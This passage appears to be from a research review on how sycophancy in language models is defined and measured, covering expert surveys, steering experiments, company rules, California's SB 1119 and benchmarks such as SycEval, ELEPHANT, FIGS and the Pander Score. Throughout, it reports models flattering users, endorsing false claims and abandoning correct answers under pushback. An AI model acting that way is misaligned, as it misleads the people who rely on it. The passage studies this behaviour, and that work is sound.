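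Almost all of the 106 experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They agreed much less about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean that any expert's ratings could replace any other's. The reliability of the average across all the experts was 0.960.

Someone who saw only the higher number might think that the experts were nearly unanimous. In fact it follows from the lower one by arithmetic. Suppose that a share *r* of the variation in individual ratings comes from real differences between the behaviours, and the rest from differences between raters and from noise. Averaging over *k* raters leaves the real differences alone and divides the rest by *k*. The reliability of the average is then

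r_k = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is the *Spearman-Brown formula*. For 106 raters at 0.184, it gives

(106 × 0.184) / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 19.50 / 20.32 ≈ 0.96

The average rating of a large enough panel will be highly reliable unless its members have nothing in common. If single-rater reliability had been 0.05, 106 experts would still have reached 0.85. The 0.960 means that a second panel of the same size would put the 24 behaviours in nearly the same order, but it is no evidence that individual experts agree. Benchmarks usually come from small teams, and by the same formula the average rating of five experts would have a reliability of 0.53.

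The low figure may also overstate the disagreement over boundaries. Nine of the 24 descriptions were meant as opposites of sycophancy, such as correcting a user's error, and Ye and colleagues reversed the scores on those nine before running their analyses. Suppose two experts both give +3 to abandoning a correct answer and −3 to correcting an error. They agree completely, but after the reversal both behaviours score +3, so the contrast they agreed on no longer counts as a difference between behaviours. The figure calculated from the reversed scores therefore mostly reflects agreement about degree.

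The negative half of the scale also caused confusion, because experts who agreed that a behaviour wasn't sycophantic could still rate it differently. One expert might give 0 to agreeing with a user who is right, meaning that this isn't sycophancy, while another might give −3, meaning that it is the opposite. Five experts told Ye and colleagues afterwards that they had been unsure about this end of the scale. The main results held however the analysis treated those five, but others may have had the same doubt without mentioning it.

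Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. The experts rated position-directed behaviour about equally sycophantic whether it was explicit (a mean of 1.13) or implicit (1.20). Behaviour directed at the person averaged 1.15 when it was explicit but 0.14, close to neutral, when it was implicit. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone or by avoiding criticism averaged 0.21. Abandoning a correct answer under pushback had the highest rating.

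In the statistical model that Ye and colleagues fitted, the effect of explicitness depends on what the reply responds to. Each step of one standard deviation towards the explicit end raises the predicted rating by

0.235 − 0.270 × R

where R is how far the behaviour concerns the user's position, also in standard deviations. For a clearly person-directed behaviour (R = −1), the increase is about 0.51 points. For a clearly position-directed one (R = +1), it is about −0.04, or practically nothing.

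This result depends on which 24 descriptions were chosen, and adding more experts would not have made it much firmer. The implicit, person-directed group includes mirroring the user's communication style, giving simpler answers to users who seem less educated, and using a positive tone that isn't aimed at the user. These are doubtful cases of sycophancy for reasons unrelated to their subtlety. A group of subtler favours, such as marking a weak essay by a lower standard without saying so, might have scored higher.

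The expert ratings only partly settle how to compare the two invented models. Almost everyone would call surrendering an answer sycophantic, so the finding that Model B surrenders twice as many as Model A holds despite the dispute over the category. The average expert would call Model A's 60 polite replies sycophantic if they mostly praise the user, but would hardly do so if they mostly apologise.

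### What ordinary readers perceive

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found that researchers measure sycophancy in five main ways, and objected that current research does not evaluate how humans perceive it.

Rehani and colleagues did ask people. They began with nine possible facets and 30 statements, drawn from the dictionaries and earlier research. Across three studies, 877 participants each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. In the two later studies, the researchers had instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user. Factor analysis reduced the list to eight statements in three groups:

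- *Uncritical Agreement*: the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, did not disagree and did not question assumptions.
- *Obsequiousness*: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- *Excitement*: it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage.

The team removed the statements about authenticity because they related inconsistently to the others and caused problems in the reliability analysis. This left out the insincerity theme found in the dictionaries.

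In the second and third studies, Obsequiousness correlated negatively with readers' trust in the chatbot (−0.26 and −0.34), and Excitement correlated positively (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical Agreement had no clear relation to trust. The total sycophancy score combines all three, and its correlation with trust was close to zero (−0.08 and −0.11). A researcher who had only the total might conclude that sycophancy hardly matters for trust, even though two of its parts are related to trust in opposite directions.

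Readers who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic (0.32 and 0.24). This link came from Excitement and Uncritical Agreement; Obsequiousness was almost unrelated to perceived empathy. Training a model to lower its total sycophancy score could therefore make it seem less empathetic, though there is less reason to expect this if the developer targets only Obsequiousness.

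Rehani and colleagues favour treating these as one construct with three parts rather than as three constructs. In the third study, a model with three factors fitted the answers better than a model with one, but the three factors correlated (between 0.44 and 0.58), and the analysis also found a general factor behind all the statements. Some of this overlap probably comes from the experiment's design. The instructions for the sycophantic chatbots asked for agreement and flattery together, so the two would rise and fall together across the conversations even if they had little to do with each other in an ordinary chatbot. A cleaner test would include chatbots that agree without flattering and chatbots that flatter while disagreeing.

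The scale also records agreement whether or not the user is right. If a user correctly says that 17 × 24 is 408 and the chatbot confirms it, the reply still counts as having "supported the user's viewpoint". The scale can therefore be used where there is no answer key, but the statements under the word "uncritical" don't establish that the agreement was uncritical.

In a fourth study, three language models used the scale to rate 838 conversations. All three separated the sycophantic chatbots from the challenging ones, which Rehani and colleagues took as a sign that automated raters can do the job of human ones. But the models seem to have used the categories differently from people. In the second study, human readers' Excitement ratings differed only slightly between the two kinds of chatbot (3.93 against 3.51 on a five-point scale). GPT-4's ratings differed much more (4.92 against 2.76),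 and the other two models showed a similar pattern. The human readers had seen only a sample of the conversations, which could explain part of the gap. An LLM judge that detects flattery may also raise its other ratings. In that case, its scores would merge three facets that people keep separate.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

Behaviours that look alike to a reader could still have different causes inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this with sums and simple factual questions to which the model demonstrably knew the answer. Write *c* for the user's claim, *y* for the model's answer and *y\** for the correct answer. They defined three behaviours:

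- *Sycophantic agreement*: y = c, but c ≠ y\*. The model repeats a false claim.
- *Genuine agreement*: y = c = y\*. The model repeats a true claim.
- *Sycophantic praise*: the reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, whatever the answer.

For each behaviour, the researchers computed a direction in the model's activations by subtracting averages, as for a persona vector. They then compared the directions at each layer by the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). In the early layers of a Qwen model, genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, so both directions represented agreement of either kind. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

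Steering gave similar results. In the larger Qwen model, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0 point. Praise was less cleanly isolated in a Llama model, where steering changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried a harder set of questions about popular misconceptions, on which the unsteered Qwen model agreed with the user's misinformation in about half its replies. The effects were weaker on these questions, but sycophantic agreement still changed 4.5 times as much as the untargeted behaviours.

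Vennemeyer and colleagues checked whether steering one behaviour also changed others. Their results are therefore better evidence than those from steering with a single "sycophancy" vector, which can shift every behaviour mixed into it. For a developer, this means that suppressing praise does not necessarily reduce agreement with false claims, and a crude attempt to suppress agreement might also make the model contradict users who are right.

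It is less clear whether the experiment shows that sycophancy is several things. Vennemeyer and colleagues built their examples so that praise and correctness varied independently, and they themselves added the praise to the replies. That design is sensible for isolating each behaviour, but it cannot show whether the two go together in replies a model writes on its own. They list the lack of a naturalistic test of praise among the study's limitations. The split between the two kinds of agreement could also have another explanation. Agreeing with a false claim means giving a false answer, so the model may be tracking truth and falsehood rather than anything specific to sycophancy. The researchers leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty and deception.

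Separate directions are also easy to find. The occupational vectors showed that researchers can distinguish a corporate lawyer from a corporate law professor inside a model, but this doesn't make "lawyer" an incoherent category. The same data can support treating sycophancy as one category or as several. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) found three HEXACO-based modes of sycophancy that were perfectly separable inside a model but shared a dominant common direction. The internal evidence supports measuring and treating agreement and praise separately, but it doesn't establish whether both should be called sycophancy.

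### Can one definition cover the different forms?

A concept can hold together because of what its instances do, even when their causes differ. Fraud includes forged cheques and invented insurance claims, which take different skills and leave different traces. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, make a case of this kind. They propose that a reply is sycophantic when it meets three conditions:

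1. *User cue*: the user expresses or implies a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
2. *Alignment shift*: the reply moves towards that cue, by agreeing, praising without grounds, or proceeding as if a premise were true.
3. *Loss of epistemic integrity*: the shift makes the reply materially worse as a guide to what is true, for instance by dropping a needed correction or overstating certainty.

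In one of their examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and asks for confirmation that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths and suggests checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other tells the user that the advisor is probably too cautious and that further revision isn't worth much time. Both replies respond warmly to the same cue, but only the one that dismisses the advisor meets the third condition, because it replaces a reasonable doubt with confidence that nothing in the conversation supports.

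The definition has advantages. It can cover explicit and implicit behaviour, and praise as well as agreement. It leaves out ordinary politeness, sympathy for a bereaved user, and changing an answer in response to good evidence. It also explains why open agreement with a false claim seems such a clear case of sycophancy, since that reply is plainly a worse guide to the truth.

Li and colleagues discuss three objections. Some researchers prefer to rely on factual accuracy, which is easier to score consistently. Li and colleagues respond that this misses answers that build on a bad assumption without stating anything false. Others want to keep the category broad while the field is young, but Li and colleagues argue that a word covering every pleasing behaviour would explain little. A third group thinks the right standard depends on the setting, such as teaching or emotional support. Li and colleagues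 accept that the details will vary but argue that the general criterion can stay the same.

Unearned praise is a harder case for the three conditions. It had one of the clear positive ratings in Ye and colleagues' survey, but it meets the conditions only if it also makes the reply less reliable. "Brilliant question!" before a correct and complete answer probably doesn't do that. Someone could argue that all unearned praise misleads people about their own abilities, but then the third condition would exclude very little praise.

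The same difficulty affects the two invented models. Suppose that a share *p* of the replies that keep the answer but apologise or praise also meet the third condition, and that the share is the same for both models. Their sycophancy scores in per cent are then

Model A: 10 + 60p
Model B: 20 + 10p

The scores are equal at p = 0.2. A is the more sycophantic model if annotators decide that more than one in five of these polite replies misleads the user, and B is if they decide that fewer do. Under the single definition, the dispute is about which replies meet the third condition rather than what the word "sycophancy" means.

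It therefore matters how consistently people can apply that condition. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, three annotators used written guidelines to classify 48 items from five domains. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.72 for loss of epistemic integrity and 0.67 for the final label. For a condition that sounds so hard to judge, 0.72 is encouraging. Oddly, agreement was lowest (0.46) on whether there was a user cue at all. If nearly every item contained a cue, a few disagreements would be enough to pull alpha down. The pilot, which Li and colleagues describe as preliminary, shows that trained people can apply the rule fairly consistently. Nobody has yet shown that the replies the rule selects have anything else in common, such as similar effects on users.

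### How companies use the word

Developers' published rules on sycophancy have widened much as the research has. Ye and colleagues traced the changes in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In May 2024 it warned against saying yes to everything, "like a sycophant". By February 2025 it had a section on sycophancy, which told the assistant not to change its stance just to agree with the user. Two months later OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that it called "overly flattering or agreeable", and acknowledged that such replies can cause distress. A passage added in October 2025 says the assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that might lead to distress.

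The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models places sycophancy beside attempts to foster excessive engagement and treats it as a matter of the user's wellbeing. Ye and colleagues conclude that OpenAI mainly treats sycophancy as a failure to inform, directed at the user's position, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of character, directed at the person. The contrast is less clear in the documents, since OpenAI's section from February 2025 also says that the assistant should not flatter users or behave like "a sponge that doles out praise", which is about the person. Ye and colleagues also observe that neither company clearly addresses implicit forms such as selective framing, and this seems better supported.

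What a company's claim to have reduced sycophancy means depends on which behaviours it counted. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on about 38,000 conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of all these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships, and said that new training data had roughly halved the relationship figure in two later models. If the measure did not count selective framing, the decline would not show whether selective framing fell too. Benchmarks built on different cells of the taxonomy can rank the same models in opposite orders.

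### How legislators use it

Lawmakers first tried to define sycophancy by its effect on the user. The March 2026 version of California's Senate Bill 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots, described "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Ye and colleagues objected that such a rule requires knowing which replies impair autonomy, which the bill did not specify. They found similar language in New York's A10379, a bill on unsafe chatbot features for minors introduced in March 2026, and in California's AB 2392, on how public colleges buy generative AI, as amended that April.

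Governor Newsom signed a revised version of SB 1119, named Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. According to the lawyers Eichen and Leong (*Adam's Law*, 2026), it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of the new duties follow on July 1. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) drops the definition of "excessively sycophantic" and uses nearly the same words about autonomy and choice to define a "dark pattern", a design choice that has that effect on users. In place of the old definition, it requires companies that let children use their chatbots to take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

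The new wording is easier to apply, because an auditor can find praise in a transcript but not impaired autonomy. It is also much narrower, covering roughly one cell of Ye and colleagues' taxonomy, explicit praise of the person. This brings the term back close to its dictionary sense, without the motive. A chatbot that agreed, in a neutral tone, with a child who insisted that 17 × 24 is 398 (it is 408) would not break this clause. Other clauses cover some related behaviour, such as encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support or claiming a special understanding of the child.

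The flattery rule may also apply to some adults, because a company must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Independent auditors will have to check compliance, so they will need a working standard for when praise is disproportionate to its context, which the statute does not provide.

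## How the standard of justified agreement changes sycophancy rankings

Researchers who measure sycophancy need a standard for how much agreement, sympathy or praise was justified. A model that sides with its users in 40 of 100 disputes agrees too often if those users were right in 10 of them, and too rarely if they were right in 80. Researchers take the standard from sources such as answer keys, human advice and probability theory, and their choice can change which model ranks as most sycophantic.

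### Answer keys

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions with known answers. They then objected to the replies and recorded whether each answer changed between right and wrong. The objections came in four strengths, from a bare contradiction to one backed by an invented citation. They call a change from a wrong answer to a right one *progressive* sycophancy and the reverse *regressive* sycophancy. The overall score adds the two.

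The models changed their answers in one direction or the other in 58.19% of cases. Gemini had the highest overall rate, 62.47%, but the lowest regressive rate, 9.25%, compared with 14.40% for ChatGPT and 18.31% for Claude. Gemini ranked first because of its progressive changes, which occurred in 53.22% of cases. Some of these may have been good behaviour, since a model that rechecks its sum after an objection and finds a mistake has done what the user wanted. But a model that drops any answer when challenged will also sometimes land on the right one, and researchers cannot tell these cases apart by checking the final answer against an answer key.

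These rates are shares of all cases, so they also depend on how often a model was right to begin with. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the chance that the model abandons a correct answer, and *g* the chance that it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Then

overall rate = a·r + (1 − a)·g

Suppose two models respond to objections in the same way, changing 20% of their correct answers to incorrect ones (r = 20%) and 80% of their incorrect answers to correct ones (g = 80%). If the first starts with 50% of its answers correct, its regressive rate is 10%, its progressive rate is 40% and its overall rate is 50%. If the second starts with 90% correct, its rates are 18%, 8% and 26%. The less accurate model looks far more sycophantic overall but less sycophantic on the regressive measure. Gemini shows the same combination, so lower initial accuracy could explain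 at least part of its ranking. Dividing regressive changes by the number of initially correct answers would remove this effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a later study of how sycophancy emerges during training, uses SycEval's procedure but reports only regressive changes.

### Human advice

For ELEPHANT, their benchmark of social sycophancy, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, compared models with people. An LLM judge marks whether each reply shows a particular behaviour, such as validating the user's emotions, and the score is a difference between two rates:

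score = share of model replies with the behaviour − share of human replies with it

On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%. The models' validation score is the difference, 50 percentage points. They scored 63 points for indirectness and 28 for accepting the user's framing.

People's habits are a convenient reference, but nothing shows that 22% is the right amount of validation, and Cheng and colleagues leave that question open. They also tested 3,777 statements containing a doubtful assumption. They had no human replies to these, so they subtracted 50% instead, and they published another version that subtracts nothing. The models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases, so the score is 36 points under one baseline and 86 under the other. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026)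 compares chatbots' public interfaces with their developer interfaces. It adapts ELEPHANT but reports the plain share of replies showing each behaviour, which is equivalent to using a baseline of zero.

None of these baselines changes the order of the models on a single behaviour, because the evaluator subtracts the same amount from every model's score. The order can change if the evaluator treats the human rate as a target and also penalises models for falling below it. Suppose people validate 22% of the time, one hypothetical model 30% and another 2%. Subtracting the human rate gives +8 and −20, so the second model ranks as less sycophantic. If the evaluator instead measures distance from the human rate, the second model ranks worse, because it is 20 points away and the first is 8 points away.

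Cheng and colleagues also used a standard that doesn't need a human rate for comparison. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. A model counts as morally sycophantic when it tells both parties they did nothing wrong, which happened in 48% of pairs. This standard distinguishes siding with the user from holding unusual moral views, since a model with unusual but consistent views would still favour only one party. However, it would give a perfect score to a model that condemned everyone.

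*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses the model's own verdict as the standard. The researchers first ask a model to comment on the narrator of a post as a third party, then present the same post as the user's own story. They count a shift in the model's stance as sycophancy. This method doesn't require agreement about who was right, but a model that excuses everybody will show no shift, so it won't be counted as sycophantic.

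### Did Gemini change places?

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the ELEPHANT study, reported that Gemini was the least sycophantic of the models it tested and noted that Fanous and colleagues had found it the most sycophantic of theirs. The studies' different definitions of sycophancy may explain the reversal, but the rankings alone don't establish this.

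SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, which weakens the comparison between their rankings. Gemini also wasn't lowest on every measure in ELEPHANT, since two Mistral models validated users' emotions less often. Much of the reversal comes from SycEval counting corrections as sycophancy. If its ranking had used only regressive changes, from right answers to wrong ones, Gemini would have been lowest there too.

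Gemini models do not always score low. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rates how strongly replies validate the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three highest-scoring models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest.

Even with identical models and no grading errors, a ranking that combines factual questions with advice depends on how much each part counts. Take two new invented models:

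| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct facts | 0% | 50% |
| Over-affirms the user in advice | 60% | 10% |
| **Combined score, 25% weight on facts** | 45% | 20% |
| **Combined score, 75% weight on facts** | 15% | 40% |

With a weight of *w* on facts, the combined scores in per cent are

Model C: 60(1 − w)
Model D: 50w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 40w

C and D both score 30% at w = 0.5. C is the more sycophantic model at lower weights, and D is at higher ones. An evaluator who pools the items has chosen a weight without stating it. For example, a test with 900 factual questions and 100 requests for advice sets w at 0.9, which gives C a score of 6% and D 46%. A developer of a mathematics tutor might want that weighting, but it would be a poor fit for a chatbot for people in difficult relationships.

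### Valid corrections and deserved sympathy

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing benchmarks penalise good replies. Its own benchmark, also called FIGS, scores sycophancy and calibrated validation separately. *Sycophancy* means giving in without a good reason, or giving disproportionate praise or blame. *Calibrated validation* means acknowledging what the user has shared, representing it accurately and leaving personal decisions to the user. If a user believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it, a good reply states that the earth is round and also recognises the humiliation.

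The researchers first repeated SycEval's procedure on 400 questions with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, using the strongest objection. With GPT-4o grading the answers, 93 exchanges counted as sycophantic; with Gemini 3.8 Flash grading the same answers, 40 did. The FIGS judge then judged 20 of those 40 not sycophantic, and the researchers read all 20. In nine, the model had corrected a real mistake. In the other 11, it had kept its correct answer, but the grader had marked the new wording as wrong.

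SycEval's method counts valid corrections as sycophancy, although changing the grader affected this result more. The FIGS judge rejected another 12 changes that the Gemini grader had labelled as wrong to right. That suggests either more grading errors or corrections the model made for a bad reason.

Pulipaka and colleagues found the same problem with SYCON Bench, a benchmark by Hong and colleagues that counts how often a model changes sides under repeated pushback. They applied its scoring to 55 conversations in which the user produces valid new evidence partway through. The scoring recorded a change of side in 25, and the FIGS judge found no fault in 14 of those. In nine other conversations the model never changed sides, so the SYCON scoring flagged nothing, but the FIGS judge failed the model for steadily accommodating the user.

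To test ELEPHANT's scorers, the team wrote pairs of replies to 50 requests for advice. Both replies in a pair opened with the same sympathetic sentence, but one reached a justified conclusion and the other simply endorsed the user. The validation scorer flagged all 50 justified replies and 48 of the 50 endorsements. The framing scorer did better, flagging 10% of the justified replies and 88% of the endorsements. That advantage mostly disappeared when the replies varied in style, with the framing scorer flagging between 70% and 96% of justified replies, depending on the style.

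They also had a model write 200 replies that offered no sympathy or hedging and challenged the user's premise wherever possible. These did very well on ELEPHANT's three scorers, which flagged only 2.5% for validation, none for indirectness and 19% for framing. But 56.5% failed on calibrated validation. In one case, a user had just discovered a dead relative's apparent affair, and the reply was a list of orders that never mentioned the grief or the shock.

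These experiments show that ELEPHANT's scorers can count appropriate sympathy as sycophancy, and that a developer who minimised the scores might produce a cold model. They don't show how often this affects ordinary replies, because the researchers constructed the examples. The researchers also examined the raw flags rather than the difference from the human rate, and left out the paired moral test. Pulipaka and colleagues say they are not claiming that the earlier rankings are wrong or that their own judge gives the true answer.

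In the main FIGS experiment, eight models each held conversations with a simulated user who pressed them over five messages. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy failures, 26.2%, and the highest rate of calibrated-validation failures, 26.4%. A leaderboard for sycophancy alone would rank it first and omit the second result. Instructing models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its rate of calibrated-validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A third prompt, which asked for accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without increasing calibrated-validation failures. The team tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

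The scenarios may be harder for some models than for others. For each setting, the team generated two scenarios and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. That model was also one of the eight they ranked.

### Evidence and the user's stance

A more principled standard for changing one's mind comes from probability theory. Bayes' rule states how far a new piece of evidence should move a belief:

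odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and users object to 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. An objection is then a third as likely when the answer is correct as when it is wrong, so it should lower the odds to 4 to 3, or about 57% confidence. A model that drops to 30% gives in too much, and one that stays at 80% gives in too little. If the model has checked a sum and is 99.9% confident in it, the same objection should lower its confidence only to 99.7%.

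BASIL, a benchmark (Atwell et al., 2025), applies such a standard. Models report explicit probabilities, and the benchmark compares their updates with Bayesian updates. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) objects that the probability a model reports when asked may differ from the confidence it conveys in an ordinary reply. A Bayesian standard also requires someone to decide how informative the user's objection was. The example assumes figures of 20% and 60%, but the real figures are hard to determine.

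Botas and colleagues avoid that decision by removing the evidence. They wrote 349 propositions, such as a claim that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety by a certain amount, and had models generate 32 prompts about each. Some prompts sound convinced, others sceptical, and a filter discards any that contain new evidence. LLM judges then estimate what odds a person would accept on the proposition if they had written the user's prompt, and do the same for the model's reply. For each proposition, the researchers fit a line

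log-odds of the model's expressed belief = α + β × log-odds of the user's expressed belief

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(p/(1 − p)). The Pander Score is the average of β across propositions, multiplied by 100. With a score of 20, a user whose apparent belief rises from 50% to 90% would move the model from 50% to about 61%. No answer key is needed, because α absorbs whatever the model thinks of the claim and β measures only how far its reply follows the user. A model that is always wrong about a claim, whoever asks, scores zero. So does one too rigid to respond to good evidence, as Botas and colleagues acknowledge.

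In ordinary conversation, the main models' scores ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for GLM-5.2. Every model's score rose when the user gave it a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a report, even though the researchers kept only cases where the truth seemed important to the user. Claude Fable 5 rose to +19 and GLM-5.2 to +70. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher when the prompts came from one of the two models used to write them rather than the other, although the ranking hardly changed.

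Grok 4.6's ranking reverses between FIGS and the Pander Score, and this comparison is better matched than the one involving Gemini because the model versions have the same names in both studies. Grok 4.6 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the eight models in FIGS, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. On the conversational Pander Score, it got +14 while GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each got +7, so it followed the user's stance about twice as strongly. The conversations differ, however, because the Pander Score uses a single reply, whereas 94% of the sycophancy failures in FIGS came after the first reply. The results could both be right if Grok leans towards the user at the start but then holds its position well under pressure.

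### Praise that the contribution has earned

For praise, the standard has to depend on what the user did. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, introduced a measure called SyPr that also takes into account what one would expect of that user. An LLM first finds each sentence of praise in a reply, notes whether it concerns the person, the process or the outcome, and gives it an intensity *m* between 0 and 1. The observed praise of type *t* is the sum of the intensities:

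P_t = Σ m_i, over the sentences i that contain praise of type t

The next step estimates how much praise was warranted. *V* is the quality of the contribution and *E* is the expected ability of the user, both from 0 to 1:

Δ = V − E
W_t = α_t · σ(β_t0 + β_tΔ · Δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ keeps warranted praise between zero and α_t. Excess praise is whatever goes beyond that amount, and the final score is a weighted sum over the three types:

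X_t = max(0, P_t − W_t)
SyPr = Σ λ_t · X_t

Suppose a user correctly works out that 17 × 24 is 408, and the model praises the answer in two sentences, with intensities of 0.9 and 0.6. This example uses the invented parameters α = 2, β_t0 = −1, β_tΔ = 4 and λ = 1.

| | Ten-year-old | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer, V | 1 | 1 |
| Expected ability, E | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Performance above expectation, Δ | 0.8 | 0.1 |
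| Warranted praise, W | 1.80 | 0.71 |
| Observed praise, P | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| **Excess praise, X** | **0** | **0.79** |

The same two sentences are acceptable for the child and excessive for the engineer. If the engineer had answered 398, Δ would be −0.9, warranted praise would fall to 0.02, and nearly all the praise would be excess.

Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the real parameters from their own judgements of 1,000 replies. In the fitted version, only Δ affects warranted praise. A brilliant answer from someone expected to be brilliant (V = 1, E = 1) therefore warrants exactly as much praise as a failure from someone expected to fail (V = 0, E = 0), which many teachers would dispute.

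Two of the researchers agreed well about which replies contained excessive praise, with a kappa of 0.742. Two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, also labelled replies after receiving a definition of praise but no training in the method. Their agreement with each other was 0.581, and their average agreement with the researchers was 0.454. Given a random excessive reply and a random acceptable one, SyPr scores the excessive one higher 91.9% of the time by the researchers' labels and 84.3% by the teachers'. Both figures are clearly better than those of an LLM judge asked directly, which scored about 70% on both sets of labels. The measure captures something that outsiders recognise, but where it draws the line between warm and excessive praise depends partly on the researchers' own judgement.

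Their human labels also illustrate the weighting problem. Overall, annotators found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which is too close to rank the two models. Claude's rate was much higher on school mathematics (17.0% against 2.8%), but GPT-5.4's was much higher on moral reasoning (49.6% against 29.6%). If a score combined only those two subjects, Claude would rank as more sycophantic if mathematics had more than about 58% of the weight, and GPT-5.4 would if it had less.

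### Two confounds in SycEval's prompts

Even after an evaluator settles on a standard, the wording of the test can produce a misleading ranking. Fanous and colleagues reported more sycophancy when the user's objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than when it came after (56.52%), and attributed the gap to timing. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that the prompts also differed in content, because an objection made in advance has to name the answer the user favours, while the two weakest objections made afterwards only told the model that it was wrong.

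In September 2026 they published tests of the missing combination, an objection that comes afterwards and names an answer. They used three small open models in five pairings of model and test format. Naming an answer made the models between 14.1 and 48.9 percentage points more likely to adopt it. When both the advance and the later objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five pairings, with the later objections having more influence.

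The effect of a user naming an answer also depends on whether corrections count as sycophancy. In one multiple-choice test, Qwen3-4B followed the user 14.1 percentage points more often overall when the user named an answer. When the model had started with a wrong answer and the user named the right one, it switched 42.4% of the time, up from 13.8%. When it had started with the right answer, it gave that up 1.0% of the time, down from 2.0%. Naming an answer therefore made this model considerably more sycophantic by SycEval's overall standard but made no real difference by the regressive standard.

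The second confound is an instruction that exists only to make grading easier, such as a request to reply with a single letter. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. After the move, on the same 36 items, Qwen2.5-3B gave up correct answers 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, which changed the gap between the two models by almost 27 points. Because the instruction's wording differed slightly between the two positions, they repeated the test in SycEval's own format with identical wording. In that test, moving the instruction lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B adopted the user's answer by 5.1 points and had no detectable effect on Qwen3-4B. They could not afford to test leading commercial models, so nobody yet knows how much either confound affected the three that SycEval originally ranked.

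## Whether human personality dimensions fit language models

Researchers are still deciding what counts as sycophancy. The classification of human personality is older and has far more data behind it, so many evaluators borrow its dimensions and report that a model is highly agreeable or conscientious. Calling a model agreeable in this sense presupposes that agreeableness is a dimension for models too. For that to be true, the behaviours grouped under that name would have to correlate in models, and models would have to differ in how agreeable they are.

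### How five dimensions came out of the dictionary

Psychologists built the Big Five from words, starting from the *lexical hypothesis* that people coin words for the differences between people that matter most to them. In 1936, Allport and Odbert searched an unabridged English dictionary and listed almost 18,000 words that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008, *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*). They separated traits such as "sociable" from passing states such as "afraid" and judgements of conduct such as "irritating", and most later researchers kept only the traits. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell reduced about 4,500 trait words to 35 variables, mainly because analysing a longer list was impractical at the time.

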